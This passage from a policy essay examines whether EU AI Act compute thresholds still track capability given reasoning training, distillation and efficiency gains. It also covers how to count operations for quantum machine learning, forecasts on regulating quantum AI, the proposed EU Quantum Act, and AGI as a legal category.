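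A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware. One Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 operations in ten weeks would take about 5,300 A100s running at full speed, and more in practice because chips spend some time waiting for data.

What a given amount of compute can achieve changes over time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that gains in algorithmic efficiency run at about sixfold a year. If so, the time for the compute behind a fixed capability to fall tenfold is

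log 10 / log 6 ≈ 1.29 years,

or about 15 months. Over the 28 months from August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to December 2026, the reduction would be about 65-fold. A level of capability that once took 10^25 operations would now take about 1.5 × 10^23, only just above the Commission's line for being a general-purpose model at all. The sixfold rate is an estimate, and efficiency need not improve equally for every ability. But even at threefold a year, the same capability would need only about a thirteenth of the compute by now.

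### What reasoning models changed

Caputo argued in early 2025 that compute thresholds would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies. The alternatives in Article 51 require somebody to evaluate a model or the Commission to make a decision, and neither is possible for every model on the market. The compute threshold is the only cut-off that a company can apply for itself. If progress moved away from pretraining, Caputo reasoned, the threshold would measure the wrong thing, and regulators who had relied on watching a few big companies might have to watch many more developers.

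Caputo also thought that the Act seemed to count only pretraining, but Recital 111 indicates that it counts computation from all activities intended to improve a model before deployment, such as "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This includes reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, but not the computation that the finished model uses to answer questions after deployment.

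Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should leave out post-training compute. They noted that scaling laws described only pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the compute of the original run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Recounting compute for every modified version would have been a lot of work for a small correction. Their position was reasonable at the time, but within a year the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model for which post-training used about 20% of the compute.

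If the developer of the earlier example model, which is just under the EU line at 9 × 10^24 operations, adds reinforcement learning that uses a fifth as much compute as pretraining, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^25. The Act then presumes systemic risk, because Recital 111 counts the added compute. A rule that counted only pretraining would not lead to that presumption, even though the added training may have improved the model's abilities more than anything else in its last months of development.

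Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, argues in an essay with policy writers from Google DeepMind that adding compute from different kinds of training into one sum is misleading, because each kind yields a different amount of capability per operation. Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's model, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition in 8,000 steps, using about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI also compares OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions, with its reasoning model o1, which scored 77% after further training that probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. This comparison is less direct because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o, and o1 also spent longer reasoning about each question.

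According to Epoch AI, the compute used for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. This could not have continued for long, because a stage that starts at a tenth of the size of pretraining catches up in three to five months at that rate, and can then grow only as fast as companies can get more chips. But the growth was enough to end the period in which pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute and a regulator could safely ignore the rest.

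Some of the compute that shapes a model is used outside its own training run. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. If a regulator counts only the student's run, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a teacher it never releases, then sell a student that appears to have taken very little compute. Synthetic data raises the same problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating text with a stronger model took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, also need their own training.

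Epoch AI's remaining objection would apply even if training compute were counted perfectly. What people can do with a model depends partly on the tools around it, such as web search, a place to run code, or software that lets it work through a long task. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, added tools that made the underlying model far more useful to programmers. A company can add such tools after release without any training, so a threshold on training compute cannot reflect them.

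### Caputo's remedies

Caputo considered several things that governments could regulate instead, including data, and had doubts about most of them. Developers might have to report training a model on sensitive biological data, or a public body might hold such data and give only vetted researchers access. This could work for a few dangerous fields, but Caputo did not expect data to be the main constraint on progress, since models can generate much of the data they need.

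Another proposal was to count all computing, including the computing used to run models. Cloud companies would report any customer who used more compute to run a model than went into training it, unless the customer had permission. The measure would cover reasoning systems, but it would also require cloud companies to learn what their customers are doing, and Caputo conceded that it might fail technically if dangerous use did not need unusual amounts of computing.

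Controlling ideas, as governments do with nuclear secrets, looked even worse, because outsiders had matched OpenAI's o1 within months with little information about how it worked. Caputo put more weight on transparency and on regulators' own capacity, including cheap automated tests that a government could run on many models.

Pretraining has not stalled since then, so large training runs remain a sensible place to look for advanced models. SB 53 also accounts for reasoning training by counting the compute used in reinforcement learning. Its main duties are a form of the transparency that Caputo recommended. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act counts the compute a model uses after release.

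### Deciding which operations count

Once a law counts more than pretraining compute, someone has to decide where training ends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposes a method for this. A year earlier, Heim, one of its co-authors, had recommended counting only pretraining compute. The study does not represent the Commission's position. The Commission's guidelines have their own annex on counting compute, which gives one approach based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture.

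Under the proposal, a computation counts toward training compute if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. Other computation does not count, because the developer could reuse the result to train something else.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows how much the answer to the second question can change the compute total. For each move, the system used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search through possible continuations and only about 10^11 to learn from the move. Counting only the updates to the network would miss more than 99% of the compute. Under the proposal, all of it counts, because the moves depended on what the system had learned so far. The same reasoning would apply to a language model that learns from its own attempts at problems.

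It is less convincing for synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate a dataset that could serve for several models, yet Recital 111 says to include synthetic data generation. Their exclusion prevents double counting and saves work, but it leaves open much of the gap that Epoch AI describes, because a strong model can pass on much of its ability through text that anyone could reuse.

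Developers would estimate their compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the formula, and report both. The regulator would use the geometric mean of the two estimates, which is the square root of their product. In 23 cases the study examined, the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose the formula gives 8 × 10^24 operations and the hardware records give 1.12 × 10^25. The geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10^24, so the model stays under the EU threshold, although the hardware estimate alone would put it over.

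Developers could skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked about them. Erben and colleagues consider this harmless because thresholds are set on a scale of tenfold steps. That is true of the system as a whole, but for a company close to the threshold, the omission can decide whether the heavier duties apply, since a counted total of 9 × 10^24 operations could mean a true total of up to 1.125 × 10^25.

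Declared compute is harder to check than supporters of the measure suggest when they call it "externally verifiable". A regulator can compare the two estimates, or look for models that perform too well for their declared compute. To find a training run that nobody declared, it would need information from cloud companies, whistleblowers or a register of large computing clusters. Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators can verify compute thoroughly without new legal powers or international agreements.

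### More models above the line

Efficiency gains make models below a fixed compute threshold more capable, while growth in spending pushes more models above it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models above such thresholds. They projected the total computing available for AI, assumed a share for training, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations and two were above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (90% interval, median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% interval, median 81).

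Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar results with a different method. Its median projection is about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its 2030 figures range from 61 in the cautious scenario to 528 in the aggressive one, which is too wide a range for a regulator to base hiring on.

Neither forecast gives the number of models the AI Act will cover. Some models never reach the European market, others are too specialised, and companies that modify a model can add to the count. The forecasts also rely on outside estimates of compute. Kaplan said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, which is a reason to treat such estimates with care.

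Kumar and Manning's more useful finding comes from a threshold that moves with the largest training run. They counted the models within a factor of ten of that run's compute at any time, and their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan for that workload. However, a model could leave the group without becoming less capable, just because somebody else had trained a bigger one.

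Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. To keep catching every model with a certain dangerous ability, lawmakers would have to lower it as training becomes more efficient. To keep watch on the most advanced models with a limited staff, they would have to raise it. Erben and colleagues prefer to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend a threshold of 10^26 for the EU. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. That motive would lead to the same threshold whether or not models between 10^25 and 10^26 were safe.

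The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law. It listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities in an internal note, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

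### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that critics expect too much of compute thresholds. A threshold should identify models that deserve closer examination, and that examination should determine the developer's duties. Other regulators use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it pays for a full assessment of ecological risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union, although smaller platforms can also do serious harm. Rules on discrimination, copyright or privacy should not depend on compute, because a small model can break them as easily as a large one.

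The AI Act mostly follows this pattern. The provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has to test it and address the risks it finds, but the threshold does not determine the remedies. Epoch AI takes a similar position and suggests that compute could help identify which models deserve scrutiny without precisely predicting what they can do.

Using the threshold to trigger a closer look answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A developer whose harmless model crosses it faces some tests and paperwork, and can try to rebut the presumption. This approach does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, because the closer look begins only above 10^25 operations. Distillation and rising efficiency both produce more such models.

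Heim and Koessler acknowledged that training compute would become a worse guide if something other than deep learning took over, or if pretraining mattered less. They expected any such shift to be gradual, which would give regulators time to add other measures. Post-training then grew so quickly that Erben and colleagues said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

The AI Act does have a safeguard for low-compute models. Article 52 requires companies to notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, and the 10^25 compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. On this wording, a company that matched the most advanced models with a thousandth of the compute would also have to notify. But because its model would be below the threshold, the company would first have to compare it with the best in the world and conclude that the stricter duties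 applied. If the company did not notify, the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative, but only if it knew the model existed.

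## Quantum AI and the rules that would apply to it

A compute threshold works only if people agree on what counts as one operation. The basic steps of a quantum computer are physical changes to a quantum state, not arithmetic in the usual sense. Some lawyers have concluded from this and other differences that quantum AI will need a different kind of law. Whether they are right depends largely on how such a system works.

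### Qubits, gates and measurement

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, called a superposition:

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

Here α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes, and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement also destroys the superposition and leaves the qubit in the state that the reading showed, so nobody can recover α and β from it.

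Gates change the amplitudes before the measurement, and a sequence of gates is called a circuit. A rotation gate, for example, turns a qubit that starts at 0 into cos(θ/2)|0⟩ + sin(θ/2)|1⟩, where the operator chooses the angle θ. Some gates act on two qubits and can entangle them, which means that describing each qubit separately no longer fully describes the pair.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2^n, so 50 qubits have about 10^15. Measuring those 50 qubits gives only 50 bits, which is why it is misleading to say, as popular accounts often do, that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. The advantage comes from algorithms that make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, which researchers know how to do only for some problems. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical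 data*, say that convincing end-to-end advantages exist only for a few specialised tasks, mainly breaking codes and simulating quantum systems.

### How a quantum model learns

Many quantum models learn in a loop between a quantum computer and an ordinary one. Suppose a bank knows what share of each borrower's payments arrived late and wants to predict who will repay a loan. It rotates a qubit by an angle x that encodes this share, then by a second angle θ, which training will adjust. It then measures the qubit and records +1 for a reading of 0, meaning "will repay", and −1 for a reading of 1.

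A single reading is random and means little, so the machine repeats the whole procedure, perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the average. For this circuit the average approaches

f(x, θ) = cos(x + θ)

An ordinary computer then works out how to change θ. It needs the slope of f, and it can get this from two more averages, one with θ a quarter turn higher and one with θ a quarter turn lower:

slope = [f(x, θ + π/2) − f(x, θ − π/2)] / 2

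For a borrower with x = 1.0 who repaid, and a starting value of θ = 0.4, the average is cos 1.4, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a 58.5% chance of reading 0. The slope is about −0.99, so lowering θ improves the prediction. At θ = 0.2 the chance is 68%. The computer makes small adjustments like this for many borrowers until the predictions stop improving.

A serious model would have many qubits and perhaps hundreds of adjustable angles, which function like the weights in a neural network. But the training loop would be the same, and it is machine learning in the ordinary sense because data determine the settings.

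### The obstacles

Loading data into a quantum computer is difficult. Twenty qubits have slightly more than a million amplitudes, so in principle they can hold a million numbers, but loading arbitrary numbers takes about a million steps. By then an ordinary computer could have read the data and perhaps finished the task. Some proposals rely on quantum random-access memory, which would let a quantum computer look up many stored entries in superposition. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this memory would need so many ordinary processors to support it that those processors could often solve the problem alone.

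Training can also fail in many large circuits because the slope it follows is almost zero nearly everywhere, which researchers call a barren plateau. In one standard case, the typical slope halves with every two qubits added. At 50 qubits it is about 3 × 10^−8. Since every reading is random, detecting such a small slope takes about 10^15 runs. A machine that made 10,000 runs a second would need more than 3,500 years to detect it once.

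Even when training has a slope to follow, the slope may lead to a poor solution. *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) proves that this happens even when a model is learning a circuit that only swaps qubits along a line. The model can get stuck at any of exponentially many settings that no small change improves.

Quantum methods also have to beat the best classical methods, which keep improving. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that seemed exponentially faster than any classical one. Two years later Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm that removed the exponential gap. Researchers have since "dequantised" a number of other quantum algorithms in a similar way. Some proofs of a quantum advantage are safer from this because they build the learning problem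 around a number puzzle from cryptography, but banks and hospitals don't need to learn that kind of problem.

### The best results so far

Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google, avoided the training problem by designing a family of circuits that an ordinary computer can train. After seeing examples, the model receives a string of bits and has to produce new strings with the right frequencies. The team prevented barren plateaus by learning the circuit in small local pieces and then joining them. But under standard assumptions about the limits of computation, no ordinary computer can efficiently produce the new strings for the hardest inputs.

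The team ran the model on a superconducting machine with 68 physical qubits. A mathematical mapping allowed the machine to represent simpler circuits with up to 816 qubits, and the team combined the mapping with data from an earlier experiment to extend the inference to 34,304 qubits. Despite the noise in the hardware, the quantum model did much better than current classical ones. This is a real advantage in generation, but the patterns came from quantum circuits that the team had designed for the purpose, so it does not follow that a quantum computer would be better at producing text or pictures.

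Zhao and colleagues worked with more ordinary data. In their method, the quantum computer receives one data sample at a time, applies a small quantum operation that depends on it, and discards it. Over many samples, these operations build up a circuit that lets a quantum algorithm access the data without storing them. To sort items with D features into two classes, the quantum computer needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of log D. The team proved that an ordinary computer with memory of about D^0.99 or less can't do this from the same number of samples. The proof doesn't rely on unproven assumptions about computation, so nobody can dequantise the result by finding a better algorithm.

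They tested the idea on film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, and on gene activity in single blood cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched classical methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. They simulated the qubits on ordinary computers. A logical qubit is also much harder to build than a physical one, since it combines many physical qubits to correct their errors. The method saves memory, which is cheap. Sixty million numbers, a million for each of 60 qubits, would take up about half a gigabyte, less than a phone has. The saving would start to matter for streams of data too large for anyone to store.

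*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) reports an advantage on smaller machines without error correction. So the field is no longer purely speculative, but its demonstrations are narrow, and none resembles a general-purpose model.

The work by Huang's team and by Zhao's team also differs in when it requires a quantum computer, which matters for law. Huang and colleagues train their model on an ordinary computer but need a quantum computer to use it. Zhao and colleagues need a quantum computer for training, but the result can be a compact classical model that runs on ordinary hardware. A rule that applied only when a company used a quantum computer to produce answers would not cover that classical model.

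### AI that designs quantum algorithms

People also use "quantum AI" in a separate sense, for ordinary AI that helps with quantum computing. An example would be a language model running on ordinary chips that discovered a new quantum algorithm for attacking lattice cryptography. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the US standards agency, NIST, published standards based on it in August 2024.

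The language model would not be quantum AI, because it would not be trained or run on a quantum computer. The algorithm would not be quantum AI either if it were a fixed procedure that learns nothing from data. A legal duty that applied only to AI running on quantum hardware would not cover the model, even though its work would directly affect what quantum computers may one day break. The model could instead fall under the rules for general-purpose models.

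### Counting quantum operations

Those rules depend heavily on training compute, and the AI Act counts it in a way that suits quantum computers badly. Article 3(67) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", the format in which ordinary computers store approximate real numbers. A microwave pulse that rotates a qubit is not such an operation. The American texts also count integer operations, but the pulse isn't one of those either.

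A regulator might instead count the arithmetic that an ordinary computer would need to simulate the gate. To simulate 50 qubits directly, a computer stores all 2^50 amplitudes, or about 1.13 × 10^15. A one-qubit gate replaces each amplitude with a weighted sum of two, which takes 14 multiplications and additions of real numbers. The cost of one gate is therefore

14 × 1.13 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations.

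Using this figure is optional, and the choice changes the result enormously. Suppose a company trains a circuit with 50 qubits, 500 gates and 100 adjustable angles. It makes 1,000 updates, each using one borrower's data. Each update requires finding the slope for every angle, which takes 200 settings of the circuit, and the company runs each setting 1,000 times. Training therefore takes 2 × 10^8 runs and 10^11 gate operations, which is less than six hours at 10,000 runs a second.

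| What the regulator counts | Training compute | Over the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ordinary computer's arithmetic, mostly averaging the readings | About 2 × 10^8 | No |
| One operation per gate | 10^11 | No |
| The cost of simulating each setting once | 1.6 × 10^24 | No |
| The cost of simulating every run | 1.6 × 10^27 | Yes |

The last two figures differ because a simulator can draw any number of random readings from amplitudes it has calculated once, whereas a quantum computer has to start again for each reading. Both are reasonable ways to count. By the last figure, an afternoon's work on a small credit model uses 160 times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. With 68 qubits, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a single gate takes about 4 × 10^21 operations to simulate, so about 2,400 gates would pass the threshold.

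Many circuits also take much less computation to simulate than this. If no gate entangles the qubits, a computer can track each one separately and needs 100 amplitudes instead of 10^15. Shortcuts also exist for circuits with little entanglement and for circuits that use only certain gates. A regulator could ask how much computation the best known simulation needs, but that figure changes whenever somebody publishes a better method, and a model could drop below the threshold without its developer doing anything.

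Even an agreed way of counting operations would leave problems. In the design by Huang and colleagues, training uses only ordinary arithmetic and takes fairly little computing. The part that ordinary computers cannot match happens when people use the model, and the AI Act doesn't count operations at that stage. Zhao and colleagues' method saves memory, which a count of operations does not measure.

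None of this matters much in practice yet. The compute thresholds concern general-purpose models, and a quantum system that only sorts film reviews would not be one. If a capable general-purpose quantum model did appear, the Commission could still designate it based on its capabilities. Most near-term quantum AI will be narrow, and the AI Act regulates narrow systems by their use.

### Kahana's forecast

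*Why Quantum AI Won’t Be Regulated Like Classical AI*, a January 2026 Stanford Law School essay by Kahana, forecasts that the use of quantum AI will lead to rules quite different from those for classical AI. Kahana takes a framework of 37 AI principles, such as fairness, security and transparency, and works out which of them quantum AI will make important. Kahana also thinks regulators should follow this forecast.

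The argument rests on the premise that the concerns a technology raises depend on how people use it. Current AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole, so lawmakers worried about discrimination and unexplained decisions. Kahana expects the near-term uses of quantum AI to be cryptography, molecular simulation and optimisation, which would not involve judging individuals.

Security would then replace fairness as the main concern. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and expose medical records, state secrets and private messages that people stored years ago. Governments would respond by requiring new encryption and checking that organisations had installed it.

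Safety and permits would displace human oversight, because a scientist who directs a quantum simulation remains in full control of it and the danger is what it might help someone make. Kahana concedes that using quantum computers to design weapons is speculative and probably decades away. But security agencies watch for strategic threats and tend to act before they arrive, while consumer regulators usually wait for complaints.

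Rules for quantum AI would put reliability ahead of explanation. Somebody who is refused a loan wants an explanation, but a chemist with a new molecule mostly wants to know whether it works. Quantum computers are also sensitive to noise and accumulate errors, so regulators would concentrate on testing their results.

Kahana's next premise is that measuring a quantum state alters it, whereas an auditor can examine a neural network's weights without changing them. Kahana concludes that tracing what happened inside a quantum system is physically impossible. Regulators would have to rely instead on records of circuit designs, settings and outcomes, and would give more weight to a developer's past conduct and resources.

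On this account, supervision should still be manageable because perhaps a dozen organisations in the world have meaningful quantum computing capacity. Countries that disagree about fairness might also agree on common rules, since broken encryption would threaten all of them.

Flick, a technology lawyer, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Why AI Regulation Won't Work for Quantum*. Flick argues that quantum computers do not pose the same threats as AI because they do not learn, evolve or base decisions on training data, and that the important issue is who controls them.

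### A quantum credit scorer

Nearly everything in Kahana's forecast depends on the premise about uses, and that premise conflates quantum computing with quantum AI. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which threatens RSA encryption, follows steps that a person wrote down and does not learn, so the AI Act's definition of AI would probably exclude it. Kahana is right that the algorithm calls for security rules, but those rules are about encryption and would be needed even if nobody ever trained a quantum model.

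Quantum models that learn from data can be used to judge people. Work by Huang's and Zhao's teams contradicts Flick's claim that quantum computers do not learn from data, and Kahana acknowledges that quantum machine learning often relies on training data much as ordinary machine learning does. Zhao and colleagues used a general method for sorting items into two classes to label film reviews "positive" or "negative". A bank could apply the same method to loan histories, with the labels "repaid" and "defaulted".

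The law would treat that bank much like any other. The Commission's guidelines already count a quantum computer as a machine, and credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list. If the scorer learns enough from data to count as AI, its provider would have to examine the training data for bias, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant could ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. None of these duties depends on the hardware. Article 15 also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so the Act already covers the concerns that Kahana expects to take over as well as those they would replace.

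Reliability and fairness can be the same problem. Suppose the bank lends to anyone whose score is at least 60%, and it calculates each score from 1,000 runs. The borrower in the earlier example has a true score of 58.5%, but the measured score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so that borrower would get the loan about one time in six. Two people with identical records could get different decisions by chance. The bank could almost eliminate this by making 100,000 runs, at a hundred times the cost. A regulator who cared about fairness would want to know how many runs the bank made.

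Kahana's point about measurement is correct as physics, but it rules out less than the essay suggests. An auditor can prepare the same quantum state again and repeat the test if the bank has recorded the applicant's data, the circuit, the trained angles, the machine's calibration that day and every reading. If the bank's 1,000 runs gave 58.5%, another 1,000 on an equally good machine should come within about four percentage points 95% of the time. A larger difference would suggest a fault or a false record.

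The auditor can look for discrimination in the same way, by changing only an applicant's postcode and running the circuit again. The auditor can also learn something about the state in the middle of the circuit by running it many times, stopping at that point and measuring. The number of measurements needed for a full description grows exponentially with the number of qubits, but a technique called classical shadows, which Zhao and colleagues use to read out their results, estimates many chosen properties from far fewer. If the quantum computer only helped with training and produced a classical model, an auditor can inspect that model like any other.

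Kahana's worry is justified in some situations. A quantum computer might one day receive its input directly from a quantum sensor, as a quantum state instead of a list of numbers. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so the bank's solution of recording the input would not work. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Huang and colleagues note, learning from quantum states is where researchers have both proved exponential advantages and demonstrated them in experiments. Such inputs are more likely in physics or medical imaging than in lending.

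Independent checks of the results could also be difficult. If a circuit is too hard to simulate, a regulator can't verify its output on an ordinary computer and needs a quantum one, quite possibly rented from the company under investigation. This problem is worse because few companies have quantum computers, which Kahana counts as an advantage. The small number also helps supervision less than it seems to, because thousands of banks and employers could rent time on the same dozen companies' machines, and each would be responsible for its own use.

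### The EU Quantum Act

Governments' first laws on quantum technology emphasise security, as Kahana predicted. On 25 November 2026 the European Commission proposed an EU Quantum Act (COM(2026) 965). According to Le Monde Informatique's *Quantum Act* (2026), it covers quantum computing, communication and sensors, along with research infrastructure and the technologies that industry needs to develop them. The Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund* describes three pillars: research, bringing the technology into use, and securing systems and supplies.

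The proposed EU Quantum Act is mostly industrial policy. Europe has about a third of the world's quantum companies, but in 2025 quantum start-ups in the EU raised €1.1 billion from private investors, while American ones raised about €7 billion. *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026) goes through the 94-page text. A new Quantum Europe Framework Initiative, run by EuroHPC, the body that manages Europe's public supercomputers, would bring national programmes under one strategy. Each member state would get at least one centre to help companies grow. Projects close to the market could become "strategic projects" with easier access to EU money.

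Under the proposal, public bodies could buy quantum technology only from companies under EU control, or from partners the EU had approved through agreements with their home countries. European subsidiaries of American and Chinese groups would not qualify, and the rule would also apply to subcontractors. The proposal's security measures aim to reduce dependence on critical foreign suppliers and to coordinate the move to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines for member states.

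The EU's proposed Quantum Act sets aside no money for research or companies, and that funding has to wait for the EU's next long-term budget. The Parliament and the Council must also approve the act before it becomes law (Xinhua, *EU proposes Quantum Act to boost quantum technology industry*, 2026), and they may change it.

None of these measures regulates quantum AI as such. *Tech-Souveränität* by Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Science Media Center Germany, contrasts the proposal with the AI Act, which deals with the risks of a technology already in use. Most uses of quantum computers are still hypothetical, and the draft has hardly any rules on standards, safety or banned practices. The legal bases also differ. According to *Quantum act* (2026), a European Parliament briefing from the week before the proposal, the Commission was working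 from the treaty articles on industry and research. The AI Act rests mainly on the single market article, which the EU uses for common product rules.

Suppose a city wants to use a quantum computer to decide which residents qualify for housing benefit. The Quantum Act would limit whose computer the city could buy, but the AI Act would still determine whether the city had to check the system for discrimination. This only partly fits Kahana's forecast, because the new security rules would add to the old fairness rules rather than replace them.

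Matthias Kettemann, a law professor at Innsbruck, writes in the same collection that he welcomes the proposal but thinks the Commission missed an opportunity to set ethical principles while most applications are still in development. Europe managed this only to a limited extent with social media and AI. The Commission could have built on the recommendation on quantum technologies that the OECD adopted in May 2026. The complaint is fair, but general principles would add little for the housing office, which already has specific duties under the AI Act. They would matter more for quantum sensors, which might be used for surveillance or in war and often involve no AI.

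### Learning from AI law

*A Future European Union ‘Quantum Act’?* (Neuwirth, 2025), written before the proposal appeared, argues that lawmakers should understand quantum technology before they legislate on it. Neuwirth, a law professor at the University of Macau, calls this understanding "quantum literacy" and wants both lawyers and the public to have it. Neuwirth warns that without it, governments will repeat the mistakes they made with AI.

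One of these mistakes was to describe regulation as a race. Governments competed to write the first or most influential AI rules, and Neuwirth argues that calling this a race encouraged haste and made cooperation harder. The EU's quantum strategy of July 2025 already refers to a "global race". Another mistake was regulating too late, as large language models were on the market long before the laws about them took effect. Governments and scholars also tended to copy existing institutions. Several proposed a world AI organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and similar proposals for quantum technology followed, with little thought about whether the model suited it.

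The Quantum Act gives Neuwirth some support. Its rules on EU-controlled suppliers fit the idea of a race, and it would shut companies from countries without an agreement out of public contracts. The advice on timing is harder to follow, because Neuwirth says both that AI rules came too late and that quantum rules should wait until people understand the subject better. The article quotes Collingridge's dilemma but does not really resolve it, since educating the public in quantum physics would take many years. It does give a reason to begin teaching officials now, while the Parliament and the Council can still change the proposal.

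Neuwirth goes further and suggests that law needs new ways of thinking drawn from quantum physics, including logic that allows for more than true and false. This is much less persuasive. The article quotes a list of everyday products that depend on quantum physics, including lasers, computer chips and MRI scanners, and courts and regulators have dealt with all of these for decades using ordinary legal reasoning. For example, regulators can limit how much laser light reaches the eye without using a theory of superposition.

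Officials would still benefit from some basic knowledge of quantum computing. An official who knows that a quantum state can be prepared again by following the same steps will not accept a company's claim that nobody can audit its credit-scoring system. One who knows what a gate is will ask how a developer calculated its compute figure.

Neuwirth also thinks that spending much time defining quantum technologies would be a waste, and prefers a broad working definition for now, such as technology that "harnesses quantum mechanical effects for its core operation". That may be good enough for a debate, but it would be a poor trigger for legal duties because it arguably covers every laser and computer chip. The article mentions a narrower definition that requires a qualitative advantage over other technologies. Under that definition, a result like Tang's could take a product outside the law even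 if the product itself had not changed.

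## Artificial general intelligence as a legal category

People disagree about what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, so legislators who wanted to use the term in a statute would first have to choose among rival definitions. By contrast, people agree on what quantum effects are, even though Neuwirth's working definition of quantum technology would cover too many products.

OpenAI and Microsoft have already used AGI as a category in a contract. Their agreement changed some of their rights once OpenAI reached AGI, and in October 2025 they added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so. They have since dropped the trigger. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's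 AGI Eras Tour*, reports that when somebody asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive gave a definition or a test.

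The statements by Brockman and Huang had no legal effect. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American pre-release review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no such check. But if a statute had imposed special duties on AGI, a regulator would have had to decide fairly quickly whether Brockman and Huang were right.

### What a regulator would have to measure

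Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scale for AGI rather than a single threshold. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* rates general systems by how well they do on most cognitive tasks. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A system that outperforms everybody is a superintelligence. The researchers rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging and thought the Competent level came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

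To apply the scale, a regulator would need a list of tasks, a group of skilled people to attempt each one, and a rule for how many the system must pass. Morris and colleagues do not specify any of these. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but decline to give a figure.

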